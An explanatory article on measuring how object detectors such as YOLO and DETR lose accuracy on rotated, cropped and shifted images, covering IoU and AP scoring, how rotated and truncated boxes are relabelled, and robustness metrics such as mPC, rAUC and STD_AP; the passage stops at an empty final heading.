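# How object detectors fail on rotated, cropped and shifted images, and how the failures are measured

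## What does an object detector do, and which image changes are natural?

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image, names each one and marks where it is. For every image it returns a list, and each entry contains a class name such as "person" or "bus", a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a bounding box, which is the tightest upright rectangle around the object. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, camera-based fire alarms use them to spot smoke, and building sites use them to check that workers wear helmets.

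Nearly all current detectors are neural networks trained on labelled photographs. Researchers compare them on a few shared datasets, mainly COCO, which contains everyday photographs with 80 labelled object classes. A good COCO score does not guarantee that a detector will still find a pedestrian when the camera tilts, when the edge of the frame cuts through the body, or when the person is farther away. In *ContextShift* (2026), a benchmark in which single objects are edited inside a scene, rotating an object reduced detectors' accuracy more than shrinking, enlarging or moving it.

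### From pixels to boxes

A street photograph, 640 pixels on each side, shows three pedestrians on a crossing and a bus behind them. The first part of the detector's network, the backbone, converts the pixels into features, which are grids of numbers where each cell summarises a patch of the picture. Early layers respond to edges and textures, and later ones to larger patterns such as a wheel or a face. The grids get coarser with depth. A typical detector of the YOLO ("you only look once") family uses three grids, with one cell every 8, 16 and 32 pixels in each direction, which gives 6,400 + 1,600 + 400 = 8,400 cells for this photograph.

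At every cell, the last part of the network, the head, predicts one candidate box and 80 scores, one for each class. That gives 8,400 candidates for four objects. Most have scores near zero, but dozens with higher scores overlap each pedestrian. Duplicates are usually removed by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and then repeats with the highest-scoring box that remains. In a crowd, a deleted box may belong to a second person.

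If a distant pedestrian is narrower than one cell of the finest grid, the bounding box may contain no cell centre. Under a common training rule, the network then gets no positive example from that pedestrian. Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Ultralytics YOLO26* and change the rule so that tiny objects also provide positive examples.

Finally, the program drops every box whose confidence score is below a threshold set by the user. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also loses more real pedestrians. When comparing detectors in *RF-DETR*, Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues (2025) used a threshold of 0.01 for the models that need suppression, because even boxes with very low confidence affect the benchmark score. A braking system needs a higher threshold. If its threshold is 0.5 and a tilt of the camera lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.6 to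 0.3, the system drops the detection, though it may still count toward the benchmark score.

This walk-through describes a one-stage detector, which predicts classes and boxes directly across the whole grid. RetinaNet and most YOLO models work this way. Faster R-CNN, the best-known two-stage detector, first proposes regions that probably contain an object, then classifies each region and refines its box. This takes longer. DETR (short for "detection transformer") starts from a fixed number of learned vectors called queries. Each query gathers information from across the image and outputs either one box or "no object". During training, an algorithm pairs each labelled object with exactly one query, so the network learns not to produce duplicates and needs no suppression step afterwards.

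The families have since become more similar. YOLO26 trains two heads together, one with many candidates per object and one with a single candidate, and can run with only the second. RF-DETR is a transformer, but Robinson and colleagues note that it effectively becomes a single-stage detector if the user removes its decoder, the part that refines the queries.

### How researchers score a detector

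A predicted box almost never coincides exactly with the labelled one, so the evaluator has to decide how close is close enough. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = area(A ∩ B) / area(A ∪ B)

Intersection over union (IoU) is stricter than it looks. If a predicted box is exactly the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far to one side, the overlap is 0.75 of the box's area and the union is 1.25, so the IoU falls to 0.60.

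Suppose the detector returns four "person" boxes for the three pedestrians. The first fits well. The second surrounds a mannequin in a shop window. The third has the right size but sits a quarter of its width too far left, and the fourth covers only the lower 30% of the last pedestrian. The evaluator sorts them by confidence and, for a required IoU of 0.5, works down the list:

| Box | Confidence | IoU with a pedestrian | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
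|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pedestrian | 0.95 | 0.92 | correct | 1/1 | 1/3 |
| Mannequin | 0.80 | 0 | false positive | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second pedestrian | 0.70 | 0.60 | correct | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Third pedestrian's legs | 0.40 | 0.30 | false positive | 2/4 | 2/3 |

Precision is the share of predictions that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found. The third pedestrian counts as a false negative, a missed object, even though the detector responded to the legs. That one poor box therefore results in two errors, a false positive and a false negative.

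Average precision (AP) condenses the list into one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall. By convention, the evaluator assigns each level of recall the highest precision reached at that recall or above. Here precision is 1 up to a recall of 1/3, then 2/3 up to a recall of 2/3, then zero, since no threshold recovers the third pedestrian. The area is 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 2/3 = 5/9, or about 0.56. This is AP50, the AP at a required IoU of 0.5.

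At an overlap requirement of 0.75, the shifted box no longer passes, and AP75 is 0.33. Plain AP is the average over ten requirements, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Both boxes pass the first three, only the first box passes the next six, and neither passes the last, so AP is (3 × 5/9 + 6 × 1/3 + 0) / 10, or about 0.37. On a real test set, the evaluator pools the predictions from all images, computes AP for each class and averages over the classes. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

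On that scale, the larger versions of the leading real-time detectors of 2026 score between 55 and 60 on COCO. Jocher and colleagues report 40.9 to 57.5 AP for the five sizes of YOLO26, at 1.7 to 11.8 milliseconds per image on a modest graphics processor. Their company, Ultralytics, released YOLO26 in January 2026. By mid-November it had announced a successor, YOLO27, but not released it. Robinson and colleagues describe the largest RF-DETR as the first real-time detector to exceed 60 AP. A separate analysis, *YOLO26* (2026), gives the same model 59.9, using figures from a leaderboard run by Roboflow, the company that built RF-DETR.

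Gaps of that size mean little, because scores also depend on how they are measured. Robinson and colleagues re-measured the medium YOLOv8, which has a published score of 50.2 AP, and got 49.3, or 47.3 in the lower-precision arithmetic that people use for speed. Detectors that don't need to be fast can score higher. *DINOv3* (2025) reports about 66 AP for a DETR-type detector built on an image model with seven billion parameters.

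### Kinds of image change

Rotation in the image plane turns the whole picture without changing which surfaces are visible. With the centre of the image as origin, a rotation by the angle θ sends the point (x, y) to (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ). A banking drone or a camera that has slipped in its mount can produce this kind of rotation. Rotation in depth happens when the object turns in three-dimensional space or the camera moves around it, so that the side view of the bus becomes a rear view, for example. No formula applied to the pixels can produce the new view, because it shows surfaces that were not visible in the first photograph. Testers need new photographs or a three-dimensional model, which is one reason in-plane rotation is much easier to study. Real events often combine the two kinds of rotation. Depending on where the camera is, a pedestrian who has fallen may look much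 like a standing one turned by 90 degrees, or very different.

A flip mirrors the image left to right or top to bottom, and no in-plane rotation can produce the same result. Designers disagree about how much flipping to use in training. Robinson and colleagues, who had self-driving cars in mind, left vertical flips out of their training because a person detector trained on upside-down people may mistake reflections in puddles for people.

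A crop keeps one rectangle of the picture and discards the rest. If the edge of the crop cuts through an object, the object is truncated. Something else inside the frame can also hide part of an object, as a parked van hides a pedestrian's legs. This is called occlusion.

A shift moves every point by the same amount, to (x + a, y + b). When a real camera pans, new scenery enters at one side of the frame, but a tester who shifts a stored photograph must fill the gap with something else. Szabó and Horváth (2021), in *Mitigating the Bias of Centered Objects in Common Datasets*, wrap the picture around so that what leaves on the right comes back on the left, but this leaves a visible seam. A change of size multiplies the coordinates by a factor s, to (sx, sy), as when the photographer zooms or the pedestrian walks away.

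Any of these changes can affect the whole image or one object in it. A tilted camera tilts the road and the houses along with the pedestrian, so their positions relative to one another stay the same. *ContextShift* changes the object but not its surroundings, which is harder for a detector that relies on context.

All these are natural transformations, changes that ordinary movement of a camera or an object can cause and that nobody has optimised to fool the model. Corruptions such as noise, blur and fog lower image quality but leave every object in its place, so the original boxes remain correct and testing is simple. A style change replaces the photograph with a drawing or cartoon of the same kind of thing. An adversarial attack is a change computed to fool a model, such as a faint pattern over all the pixels or a printed patch on a jacket.

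The line between natural changes and attacks is not always clear. A tester who tries every angle and reports only the worst one is also optimising, though crudely. A detector that resists one kind of change may not resist another. The detector in *DINOv3* has a pronounced lead on COCO-O, a test set with sketches, cartoons and bad weather, but that result doesn't show how well it would handle a photograph turned on its side.

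### What should change in the answer

An image classifier gives the whole picture a single label. If the street photograph shifts by 40 pixels, the label "street" should stay as it was. Mathematicians call such an output invariant: for an image I, a transformation T and a model f, f(T(I)) = f(I). A detector with invariant boxes would be useless, since its boxes would stay behind while the pedestrians moved. Its boxes should be equivariant, which means that they transform along with the picture: f(T(I)) = T(f(I)). If the bus occupied the columns from 400 to 580, then after a shift of 40 pixels to the right the correct box runs from 440 to 620. If the picture doubles in size, so do all the coordinates. (Rotation needs more care, because a turned rectangle is no longer upright.)

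When an image is shifted, rotated or flipped, a detector should usually give each object the same class name and move its box to match. But a left-right flip turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign, and a half turn makes a 6 into a 9. Which image changes should leave the class name the same therefore depends on the classes and on how the detector is used.

Convolutional networks, the older and still common kind, are partly built to handle shifts. They slide the same small filters over every position, so a pattern that moves in the image also moves in the feature grid. Coarser grids and the artificial padding around the border make this correspondence inexact. Ordinary convolutions have no similar built-in way to handle rotation or changes in size, so the network has to learn from examples what a tilted or tiny pedestrian looks like.

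### What the photographs leave out

The people who took those example photographs mostly stood upright, held the camera level and pointed it at whatever interested them. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* (2020) calls this photographer's bias and notes that it makes position a useful clue to an object's class, because the sky is usually at the top of the image and a sofa near the bottom. A network can rely on this clue and still score well, because the makers of a data set normally split one collection into training and test parts, so the test photographs have the same bias. If one pedestrian in a hundred is lying down, a detector that misses all of those lying down loses only one percentage point of recall.

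Random crops during training do not solve the problem. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (2018) suggests that this is because a classifier can reach zero training error with a rule that ignores shifts only in typically framed pictures, and nothing in training rewards it for ignoring them in other pictures. The measurements are consistent with this explanation. When pictures were embedded at close to 220 pixels, shifting or resizing them by one pixel changed the answer about 10% of the time. At close to 100 pixels, a size less typical of the training photographs, the answer changed about 30% of the time for modern networks.

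COCO is better than most collections in this respect. Its makers wanted cluttered, everyday scenes, and *Microsoft COCO* (2014) reports that they searched the photo site Flickr for pairs such as "dog + car" because searches for a single class tended to return large, centred animals. Even so, Szabó and Horváth found that COCO's objects were concentrated in the middle of the frame, with the edges nearly empty. Test sets built to be difficult can have the same flaw. *Corner Cases* (2025) cites Taesiri and colleagues, who found that classifiers were most accurate on crops from the centre of the picture in two such sets, ImageNet-A and ObjectNet.

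A single AP figure can conceal large differences in accuracy between parts of an image. In *Zone Evaluation*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2023) divided each image into five nested zones, from the centre to the border, and computed AP separately for the objects centred in each. Deformable DETR, a transformer detector with 46.1 AP on COCO, scored 51.2 in the innermost zone and 36.3 in the outermost. The innermost zone covers only 4% of the image's area, and the other four zones all scored below 46.1. On a collection of photographs of construction helmets, however, another detector did about as well in the middle as around it, and only slightly worse at the border.

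Researchers disagree about whether networks are weak near the edge of the frame. Szabó and Horváth concluded that they are, after finding that the confidence of Mask R-CNN, a two-stage detector, dropped as smaller objects approached the border, even when the whole object was still in view. Zheng and colleagues dispute this conclusion. They cut 14,976 objects out of a test set, scaled them to one size and pasted them on black in a three-by-three grid. The middle cell had no advantage, but objects that came from the centre of their original photographs were easier to detect wherever they were pasted.

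The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Szabó and Horváth moved their objects up to the frame, whereas an object in an outer cell of such a grid may not touch it. Truncation probably also plays a part, because a pedestrian cut off by the frame is still incomplete when pasted into the middle of the image.

Aerial photographs have no natural "up" and no favoured centre, so they help test whether photographer's bias causes the sensitivity to shifts. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* repeated its shift tests on DOTA, an aerial collection with 188,282 labelled objects, and found detectors only slightly steadier there than on COCO. This suggests that photographer's bias helps to hide the sensitivity but is not its main cause.

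## What is the correct answer after rotation or cropping?

Researchers who test detectors on rotated or cropped images usually start from photographs that already have labels. Changing the image makes the old boxes wrong, so the tester has to produce new ones. For a shift, the tester just adds an offset to each coordinate. For a rotation or a crop, the old box often doesn't contain enough information to work out the new one, so the tester has to guess or find out more about the object. A bad guess lowers the detector's score even when its boxes are perfect, which looks the same in the results as a real loss of accuracy.

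### Why the old box is not enough

A football and a square road sign can have the same bounding box, say 100 by 100 pixels. After the image is rotated by 45 degrees, the football still needs a 100 by 100 box, but the sign stands on one corner and needs a 141 by 141 box, which has twice the area. The correct box after rotation therefore depends on the object's shape, which the original box does not record.

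The problem is worse for thin objects. A pole that runs from corner to corner of a 100 by 40 box needs a box of about 107 by 15 after a 30-degree rotation in one direction, and about 67 by 85 after the same rotation in the other.

*Towards Rotation Invariance in Object Detection* (Kalra, Stoppi and colleagues, 2021) states the problem formally. Let S be the set of points that belong to the object, R^θ(S) those points rotated by the angle θ, and B(S) the tightest upright box around S. The correct label after rotation is B(R^θ(S)). The data set contains only B(S), and many different shapes have the same B(S), so the correct label usually cannot be determined from the original box. Quarter turns are the exception, because each side of the old box becomes a side of the new one. The uncertainty is greatest halfway between quarter turns, at 45 degrees, 135 degrees and so on.

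An oriented box can be tilted, so it can rotate with the image. Some aerial data sets have these boxes, but COCO and most other collections of everyday photographs do not.

### Three rules for the rotated box

The most common rule encloses the old box. Take a box of width w and height h, with its centre as origin, so that its corners lie at (±w/2, ±h/2). After a turn by θ, the corner farthest to the side is (w/2)|cos θ| + (h/2)|sin θ| from the centre. Doubling this gives the new width W, and the same reasoning gives the new height H:

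W = w|cos θ| + h|sin θ|, H = w|sin θ| + h|cos θ|

Kalra and colleagues call this the largest box. It always contains the whole object, but it is correct only if the object reaches the relevant corners of its old box.

The ellipse rule assumes that the object is the largest ellipse that fits in the old box. Its points are ((w/2) cos t, (h/2) sin t), with t running through a full circle. After the turn, the horizontal coordinate is (w/2) cos θ cos t − (h/2) sin θ sin t. An expression of the form A cos t − B sin t has the maximum √(A² + B²), so

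W = √(w² cos² θ + h² sin² θ), H = √(w² sin² θ + h² cos² θ)

The outline rule makes no assumption about the object's shape. The tester rotates every point of the object's outline and uses the smallest and largest x and y coordinates as the edges of the new box. The box is as accurate as the outline, but the rule works only for objects that someone has already outlined.

When a 100 by 40 box is rotated 30 degrees, the largest box is about 107 by 85 and the ellipse's box is about 89 by 61. If the object is an ellipse, the smaller box is correct and lies entirely inside the larger one. Their IoU is 5,407 / 9,023, or just under 0.60, so a perfect prediction scored against the largest-box label would pass at an IoU threshold of 0.5 and fail at 0.75. On a test set of only such objects, a perfect detector would score 100 AP50, 0 AP75 and 20 AP.

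A rotation of only 10 degrees lowers the IoU between the boxes from the same two rules to 0.71, below the 0.75 that AP75 requires.

The ellipse rule can also be wrong. It gives too small a box for a bus seen from the side, which nearly fills its original box, so the largest box is almost exactly right. Both rules do badly on the diagonal pole when it is turned in one direction, with an IoU of 0.24 for the ellipse and 0.18 for the largest box. Which rule does better on average depends on the shapes of real objects.

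### How accurate the labels are

To compare the rules, Kalra and colleagues generated random shapes that touch each side of a box once, rotated them, and measured how well each rule's box overlapped the correct one. The average IoU was 60.8% for the largest box and 72.9% for the ellipse. They also ran an optimisation to find the best shape to assume. It started from the full rectangle and converged to an ellipse, again with an IoU of 72.9%.

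Using only shapes that touch each side once excludes true rectangles, which favours the ellipse. But the same analysis with outlines from COCO gave very similar results.

They then scored the labels as if a detector had predicted them, all with equal confidence:

| Rotation | Largest box, AP50 | Ellipse, AP50 | Largest box, AP75 | Ellipse, AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 98.2 | 99.6 | 59.2 | 86.8 |
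| 20° | 93.8 | 98.6 | 25.6 | 56.2 |
| 30° | 86.3 | 97.0 | 19.9 | 47.2 |
| 40° | 82.9 | 96.5 | 17.3 | 46.5 |

The IoU of two boxes does not depend on which one is the label, so the table also shows roughly what a perfect detector would score against these labels. At 20 degrees, largest-box labels would lower its AP75 to about 26, and a tester who reported that drop as the effect of rotation would be measuring errors in the labels. Ellipse labels are accurate enough for AP50 at all four angles, but beyond small angles they are too inaccurate for AP75 and for plain AP, which includes the strict thresholds.

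This is why careful rotation tests compute the new boxes from object outlines. Kalra and colleagues did this with COCO's outlines when they rotated its validation images by up to 40 degrees. Their four other data sets lacked complete outlines, so they tested those only upright. Shibata, Tanaka and Okutomi, in *Robustizing Object Detection Networks Using Augmented Feature Pooling*, also used rotated outlines to make the boxes for COCO-Rot, a version of COCO rotated to arbitrary angles. When they instead drew each new box around the rotated old box, the object filled a smaller share of the box at every angle except multiples of 90 degrees.

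Turning the detector's boxes back and comparing them with the original labels makes the problem worse, because each returned box needs another upright box around it. In the example above, the correct box of 89 by 61 grows to about 107 by 97 on the way back. Its IoU with the original 100 by 40 label is 0.38, so a perfect prediction fails even at a threshold of 0.5.

Hosang, Benenson and Schiele (2014), in *How good are detection proposals, really?*, encountered this effect. They tested whether methods for generating region proposals, the candidate boxes from which two-stage detectors start, proposed the same boxes before and after a small rotation. Even boxes placed at random, without regard to the image, matched less well after a rotation. They attributed this to the matching of rotated boxes.

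Common software still encloses the old box unless the user chooses otherwise. *Rotate*, a function in the widely used image-alteration library Albumentations, uses the largest box by default and offers the ellipse as an option. NVIDIA's DALI library also expands the box by default. It has a "fixed" mode, which keeps the old width and height, and a "halfway" mode between the two, but NVIDIA advises against both for long, thin boxes at large angles. For example, the 100 by 40 box should become 40 by 100 after a quarter turn, so the "fixed" box has an IoU of only 0.25 with the correct one.

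People use these functions mainly to vary training pictures, where oversized labels also teach the detector to draw oversized boxes.

### What to do with an object that the crop cuts

When a crop cuts through an object, the tester has to choose how to label it. Suppose a pedestrian's box is 50 pixels wide and 200 tall, and the crop keeps only the top 80 pixels of it. The tester can clip the box to the frame, which makes it 50 by 80, keep the full box, with 120 pixels of its height outside the image, or drop the label because too little of the person is visible.

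When only 40% of a pedestrian's full box is inside the frame, a predicted box that fits the visible part exactly has an IoU of 1 with the clipped label and 0.40 with the full-extent label. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, that prediction counts as a false positive under full-extent labels, and the pedestrian counts as a false negative. A detector that correctly guesses where the feet are matches the full-extent label but not the clipped one. In general, an exact box around the visible part reaches the 0.5 threshold under full-extent labels only if at least half of the full box is inside the frame.

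Kar, Tulsiani and colleagues (2015), in *Amodal Completion and Size Constancy in Natural Scenes*, measured the gap between the two conventions on real photographs. They used PASCAL 3D+, a data set with approximate three-dimensional models already aligned to objects of 12 rigid classes, such as cars and chairs. They projected these models into the picture to get full-extent boxes. For truncated objects, the visible box had an average IoU of 0.52 with the full box. A network they trained to extend the visible box raised the average only to 0.57.

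The models' imprecision probably accounts for part of that gap. The two boxes should be identical for a fully visible object, but the average over all objects was only 0.66. If the models were exact, more than 80% of the objects would have to be truncated or occluded to produce an average that low.

COCO's annotators, like those of most data sets, marked only the visible part of each object, and detectors trained on COCO learn to do the same. Scoring them against full-extent boxes would mostly measure the difference in convention. The full extent is more useful for planning a car's path, since the hidden part of a van also takes up road, but it is harder to label. Hsieh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *TAO-Amodal*, had annotators draw full-extent boxes for 833 classes of objects in 2,907 videos, on a canvas twice the width and height of the image. The annotators marked about one in seven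 boxes for completely hidden objects as uncertain. *AmodalBox* (2026) automates the labelling for three-dimensional boxes, but needs laser scans as well as images, and a generated model of each object. Full-extent labels are easier to get when a tester crops a stored photograph, because the original label already shows how far an object extends if it was whole before the crop.

Clipping a box to the crop can also leave it too large for the visible part of the object. The box around a pedestrian with both arms stretched out may be 160 pixels wide. If the crop keeps only the head, which is 24 pixels wide, the clipped box is still 160 pixels wide, and its IoU with the correct box is 0.15. Here too, the remedy is to crop the object's outline and draw a new box around what remains.

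Dropping labels changes the score in another way. Suppose a crop leaves two whole pedestrians and the forearm of a third. Detector A returns correct boxes for all three, with confidence 0.9 for one whole pedestrian, 0.8 for the forearm and 0.7 for the other whole pedestrian. Detector B finds only the two whole pedestrians.

| Treatment of the forearm | AP50 of detector A | AP50 of detector B |
|---|---|---|
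| Label kept | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Label deleted | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Area marked "ignore" | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Deleting the label reverses the ranking of the two detectors, because a correct detection then counts as a false positive. An "ignore" area, where the evaluator counts neither hits nor misses, is fairer to both, but the detector that found more gets no credit for it.

Data sets differ on how much of an object must be visible for it to count. Under the Purdue CAM2 Project's *CAM2 Image Labeling Guidelines*, mostly copied from the rules for the older PASCAL VOC data set, annotators skip an object if less than 10 to 20% of it is visible, and flag it as "truncated" if more than 15 to 20% of it lies outside the box. Under UT Austin's *Guidelines*, annotators ignore any object with less than half of it inside the image. According to *Object Detection Evaluation 2012*, the KITTI driving benchmark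 allows at most 15% truncation at its easy level and 30% at its moderate level, and does not count detections in "don't care" areas as false positives. The pedestrian with 40% showing would be labeled under the CAM2 rules, ignored under UT Austin's, and excluded from KITTI's easy and moderate levels.

Software defaults also differ. According to PyTorch's *Transforms on Rotated Bounding Boxes*, TorchVision clips upright boxes to the frame by default. Albumentations does too, but its default minimum visible fraction is zero, so a sliver of sleeve can keep the label "person". NVIDIA's rotation function, when it keeps the original frame size, drops a box if less than 10% of the box's area remains in view. The visible share of the object may be quite different, because an expanded box has empty corners.

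### Side effects of editing the picture

Even with perfect labels, a rotated photograph differs from one taken with a tilted camera. Rotation leaves gaps in the corners of the frame, and as with a shift, there is no real scenery to fill them. Rotating a square photograph by 30 degrees inside its original frame leaves about 15% of the frame empty and cuts off the same share of the scene.

Albumentations fills the gaps left by rotation with black by default. Few training photographs contain black triangles, so they may cause part of any drop in accuracy. The other fill options also have drawbacks. For example, reflecting the picture at its border can put an unlabeled mirror image of a pedestrian in the corner, and if the detector finds it, the detection counts as a false positive.

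Hosang and colleagues avoided artificial corners by cropping. They found the largest rectangle with the original picture's proportions that still fits inside the picture after a rotation of 20 degrees, their largest angle. They then used a crop of that size at every angle, so that neither the frame nor the scale changed. The crop shows less of the scene. A square picture keeps 61% of its area if the largest angle is 20 degrees, and only half if it is 45.

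Even with cropping, objects enter and leave the frame as the angle changes. If the tester counts a pedestrian who has left the frame as missed, the detector loses recall for a person who isn't in the image. If the tester removes the label, the scores at different angles are computed on different sets of objects. Objects near the corners leave first, and since Zheng and colleagues found lower AP towards the border of COCO pictures, removing them could make a rotated test easier. Scoring only the objects that stay in view at every angle avoids these problems. In a square frame, an object stays in view at every angle if it lies entirely within the largest circle that fits the frame.

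Another way to keep everything in view is to shrink the rotated picture to fit the original frame, as Albumentations' *SafeRotate* does. For a square picture turned by 30 degrees, the scale is 0.73, so a pedestrian 100 pixels tall now measures 73 pixels from head to foot. If accuracy then falls, the tester can't tell how much of the fall is due to the angle and how much to the smaller size.

Rotation also blurs the picture slightly, except at quarter turns, because the new pixels fall between the old ones and the software calculates their values from several neighbours. One way to estimate the effect is to turn the picture by 30 degrees and back, then test the detector on the result. The picture is upright again, so the old labels still fit every object that stayed in view, but the software has resampled it twice.

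Hosang and colleagues found that even small changes in pixel values, such as those from light JPEG compression, made most of the proposal methods they tested propose noticeably different boxes. The researchers suspected that the cause was superpixels, the small patches of similar neighbouring pixels from which those methods built their boxes. Current detectors do not use superpixels, so they may be less sensitive to such changes.

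Cropping also changes the size of objects if the software enlarges the result. When a tester cuts a 320 by 320 piece from a 640 by 640 photograph and the software enlarges it to 640 by 640, every object doubles in width and height. A distant pedestrian who was hard to detect may become easy to detect, and this gain can hide losses on objects that the crop truncated. Albumentations' *Bounding Box Augmentation for Object Detection* recommends a crop that keeps every box and then resizes the picture, because this varies both scale and proportions. That variation is useful in training, but in a test it mixes the effects of several changes.

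To isolate the effect of truncation, the tester can place the crop on a blank canvas at its original scale, but this brings back the problem of artificial borders. Alternatively, the tester can compare the enlarged crop with a second crop that is enlarged by the same factor and contains the whole object.

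## Which numbers report the loss of accuracy?

A detector tested at several angles has a separate AP for each angle, and papers usually condense these into one or two numbers. The choice of number can change which of two detectors looks more robust. The table below gives invented results for one detector, tested on pictures that are correctly labeled at every angle and contain an average of seven objects. The error counts assume a fixed confidence threshold.

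| Rotation | AP | Share of upright AP | Missed objects per image | False positives per image | Predictions per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 40 | 100% | 2.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| 15° | 36 | 90% | 2.8 | 1.5 | 5.7 |
| 30° | 30 | 75% | 3.5 | 1.4 | 4.9 |
| 45° | 20 | 50% | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

### Drops, shares and averages

The simplest number is the absolute drop, AP(0) − AP(θ), which is 4, 10 and 20 points at the three angles. Dividing it by the upright AP gives the relative drop, here 10%, 25% and 50%. Some papers instead report AP(θ) / AP(0), the share of its upright accuracy that the detector retains.

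Absolute drops can make weak detectors look more robust than they are, because a detector with an AP of 15 cannot lose 20 points. Relative drops can have the same effect. In *Robust Onion*, Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026) tested open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever the user names in words, on pictures with reduced quality. One version of the FIBER-B detector fell from 15.5 to 10.9 AP on pixelated pictures, retaining 70% of its AP. Another version, trained further on COCO, fell from 58.4 to 36.6, retaining 63%. The second version has the larger drop by either measure, but its AP on the pixelated pictures is still more than three times as high.

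Pathak and colleagues chose the retained share because it does not depend on a detector's absolute accuracy, but in their results the more accurate detectors tended to retain a larger share. The share also depends on the test pictures. Under strong pixelation, detectors retained about 60% of their accuracy on ODinW-13, a group of 13 smaller data sets, nearly twice the share they retained on COCO. The researchers attribute this to the larger and more isolated objects in ODinW-13. About 42% of COCO's objects measure 32 by 32 pixels or less, compared with about 10% in ODinW-13.

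When a test includes several kinds of change, each at several strengths, the usual summary is an average. Michaelis and colleagues introduced the standard version in 2019 with COCO-C, a copy of COCO's test pictures with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities each. Mean performance under corruption (mPC) averages AP over all 75 combinations, and relative performance under corruption (rPC) divides the result by the AP on clean pictures:

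mPC = (1 / (N_c N_s)) Σ_c Σ_s AP(c, s), rPC = mPC / AP(clean)

Here c indexes the N_c corruptions and s indexes the N_s severities. The same formulas work for rotation. For the invented detector, the mean AP after rotation is (36 + 30 + 20) / 3 = 28.7, and the relative figure is 28.7 / 40 = 72%.

An average doesn't show how the loss is distributed. A detector that scores 29, 29 and 28 at the three angles has the same mean as one that scores 36, 30 and 20, but only the second fails badly at 45 degrees. mPC, which averages over different kinds of change, also gives fog and JPEG compression equal weight, whether the camera is in a foggy harbour or a warehouse.

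### The area under the severity curve

A plain average also depends on which angles the tester happened to choose. *ContextShift* instead uses the relative area under the severity curve (rAUC). The tester plots AP against severity, joins the points with straight lines, and divides the area under them by the area that the clean AP would give over the same range:

rAUC = (1 / (AP(clean) × (s_n − s_1))) × Σ ((AP(s_i) + AP(s_{i+1})) / 2) × (s_{i+1} − s_i)

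In the invented series, AP averages 33 between 15 and 30 degrees, so the area over those 15 degrees is 495. Between 30 and 45 degrees, AP averages 25 and the area is 375. The total area is 870. A constant AP of 40 over the same 30 degrees would give 1,200, so the rAUC is 870/1,200, or 0.725.

The rAUC of 0.725 is slightly above the mean share of 0.717 because the rAUC gives the two end points half the weight of the middle one. The difference grows when the angles are unevenly spaced. Suppose the tester adds measurements at 40, 42 and 44 degrees, and they lie exactly on the line between the old points. The mean share falls from 0.72 to 0.63, even though the detector hasn't changed, because four of the six angles are now between 40 and 45 degrees. The rAUC stays at 0.725.

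The rAUC still depends on the range of severities included. *ContextShift* measures the area from the lowest severity above zero, so it uses the clean AP only as the divisor. If the tester includes the upright pictures in the curve, the invented detector's rAUC rises to 0.80. An rAUC can also exceed 1, as it did in *ContextShift* when objects were enlarged.

The area is meaningful only if the horizontal axis measures a real quantity. Degrees and pixels do, but the severity numbers of corruption tests often don't. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, measured how strongly each corruption altered COCO's pictures at severities 1 to 5. By all three standard measures of image difference they used, the elastic transform, which warps the picture as if it were printed on rubber, was stronger at severity 2 than at severity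 5. Another distortion, jitter, had practically the same strength at all five levels. A "level 3" blur from one software library was also not equivalent to a "level 3" blur from another.

A 30-degree rotation, by contrast, is the same in every study, so curves from different studies are easier to compare, provided the studies also fill the corners and draw the boxes in the same way.

### Spread and the worst case

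Satellite pictures have no natural upright position, so there is no obvious clean AP to divide by. For such pictures, Liu, Pan and Lei (2017), in *Learning a Rotation Invariant Detector with Rotatable Bounding Box*, proposed STD_AP, the standard deviation of AP over angles. They rotated the test pictures in steps of 10 degrees, computed AP at each step, and measured how far the values spread around their mean:

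STD_AP = √((1/n) Σ (AP(θ_i) − mean AP)²)

For ships, Faster R-CNN had an STD_AP of 5.5 points, compared with 0.9 for the paper's own detector, which predicts tilted boxes. For aeroplanes, every detector tested stayed below 1 point.

The mean of the invented series, including the upright value, is 31.5. The deviations from it are 8.5, 4.5, −1.5 and −11.5, so STD_AP is 7.5. Some software divides by n − 1 instead of n, which gives 8.7. Liu and colleagues do not say which version they used, but over the 36 steps of a full circle the two differ by less than 2%.

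A detector can have a low spread and still be inaccurate. One with an AP of 20 at every angle has an STD_AP of zero, although the invented detector's AP is at least as high at all four angles and twice as high on upright pictures. Reversing the order of the values doesn't change the spread, so the spread doesn't show whether a detector does best on upright or tilted pictures.

Liu and colleagues also introduced STD_AS, a measure that needs no rotated pictures. They grouped the objects in the original pictures by the direction they pointed and computed the standard deviation of the groups' average confidence scores. STD_AS is more sensitive than STD_AP to the object's own direction, and less sensitive to rotation of the background. For ships, Faster R-CNN had an STD_AS of 13.8 points, compared with 1.6 for the detector with tilted boxes.

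The worst case over a range is simply the lowest AP in it. For the invented detector this is 20, or 50% of the upright value. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025) uses such a minimum for corruptions. Its generalization ability measure (GAM) is the lowest AP over all corruptions at one severity:

GAM_s = min_c AP(c, s)

The minimum shows a collapse that an average could hide. But it ignores every other result, and it can only stay the same or fall as the tester adds conditions, so a worst case over a range of 45 degrees is not comparable with one over 90. With GAM, level 3 may also be mild for one corruption and severe for another, so the minimum may mostly reflect which corruption has the harshest settings. In the DetecBench experiments, using averages instead led to the same conclusions.

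The lowest AP over a whole test set can also understate the risk that a detector will miss a given object. Suppose a detector finds nine of ten pedestrians at each of three angles but misses a different one each time. Its worst recall is 90%, but it detects only seven of the ten pedestrians at all three angles. A stricter test searches for the worst change for each image separately. *Shift Equivariance in Object Detection* does this for small shifts.

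### Effective robustness

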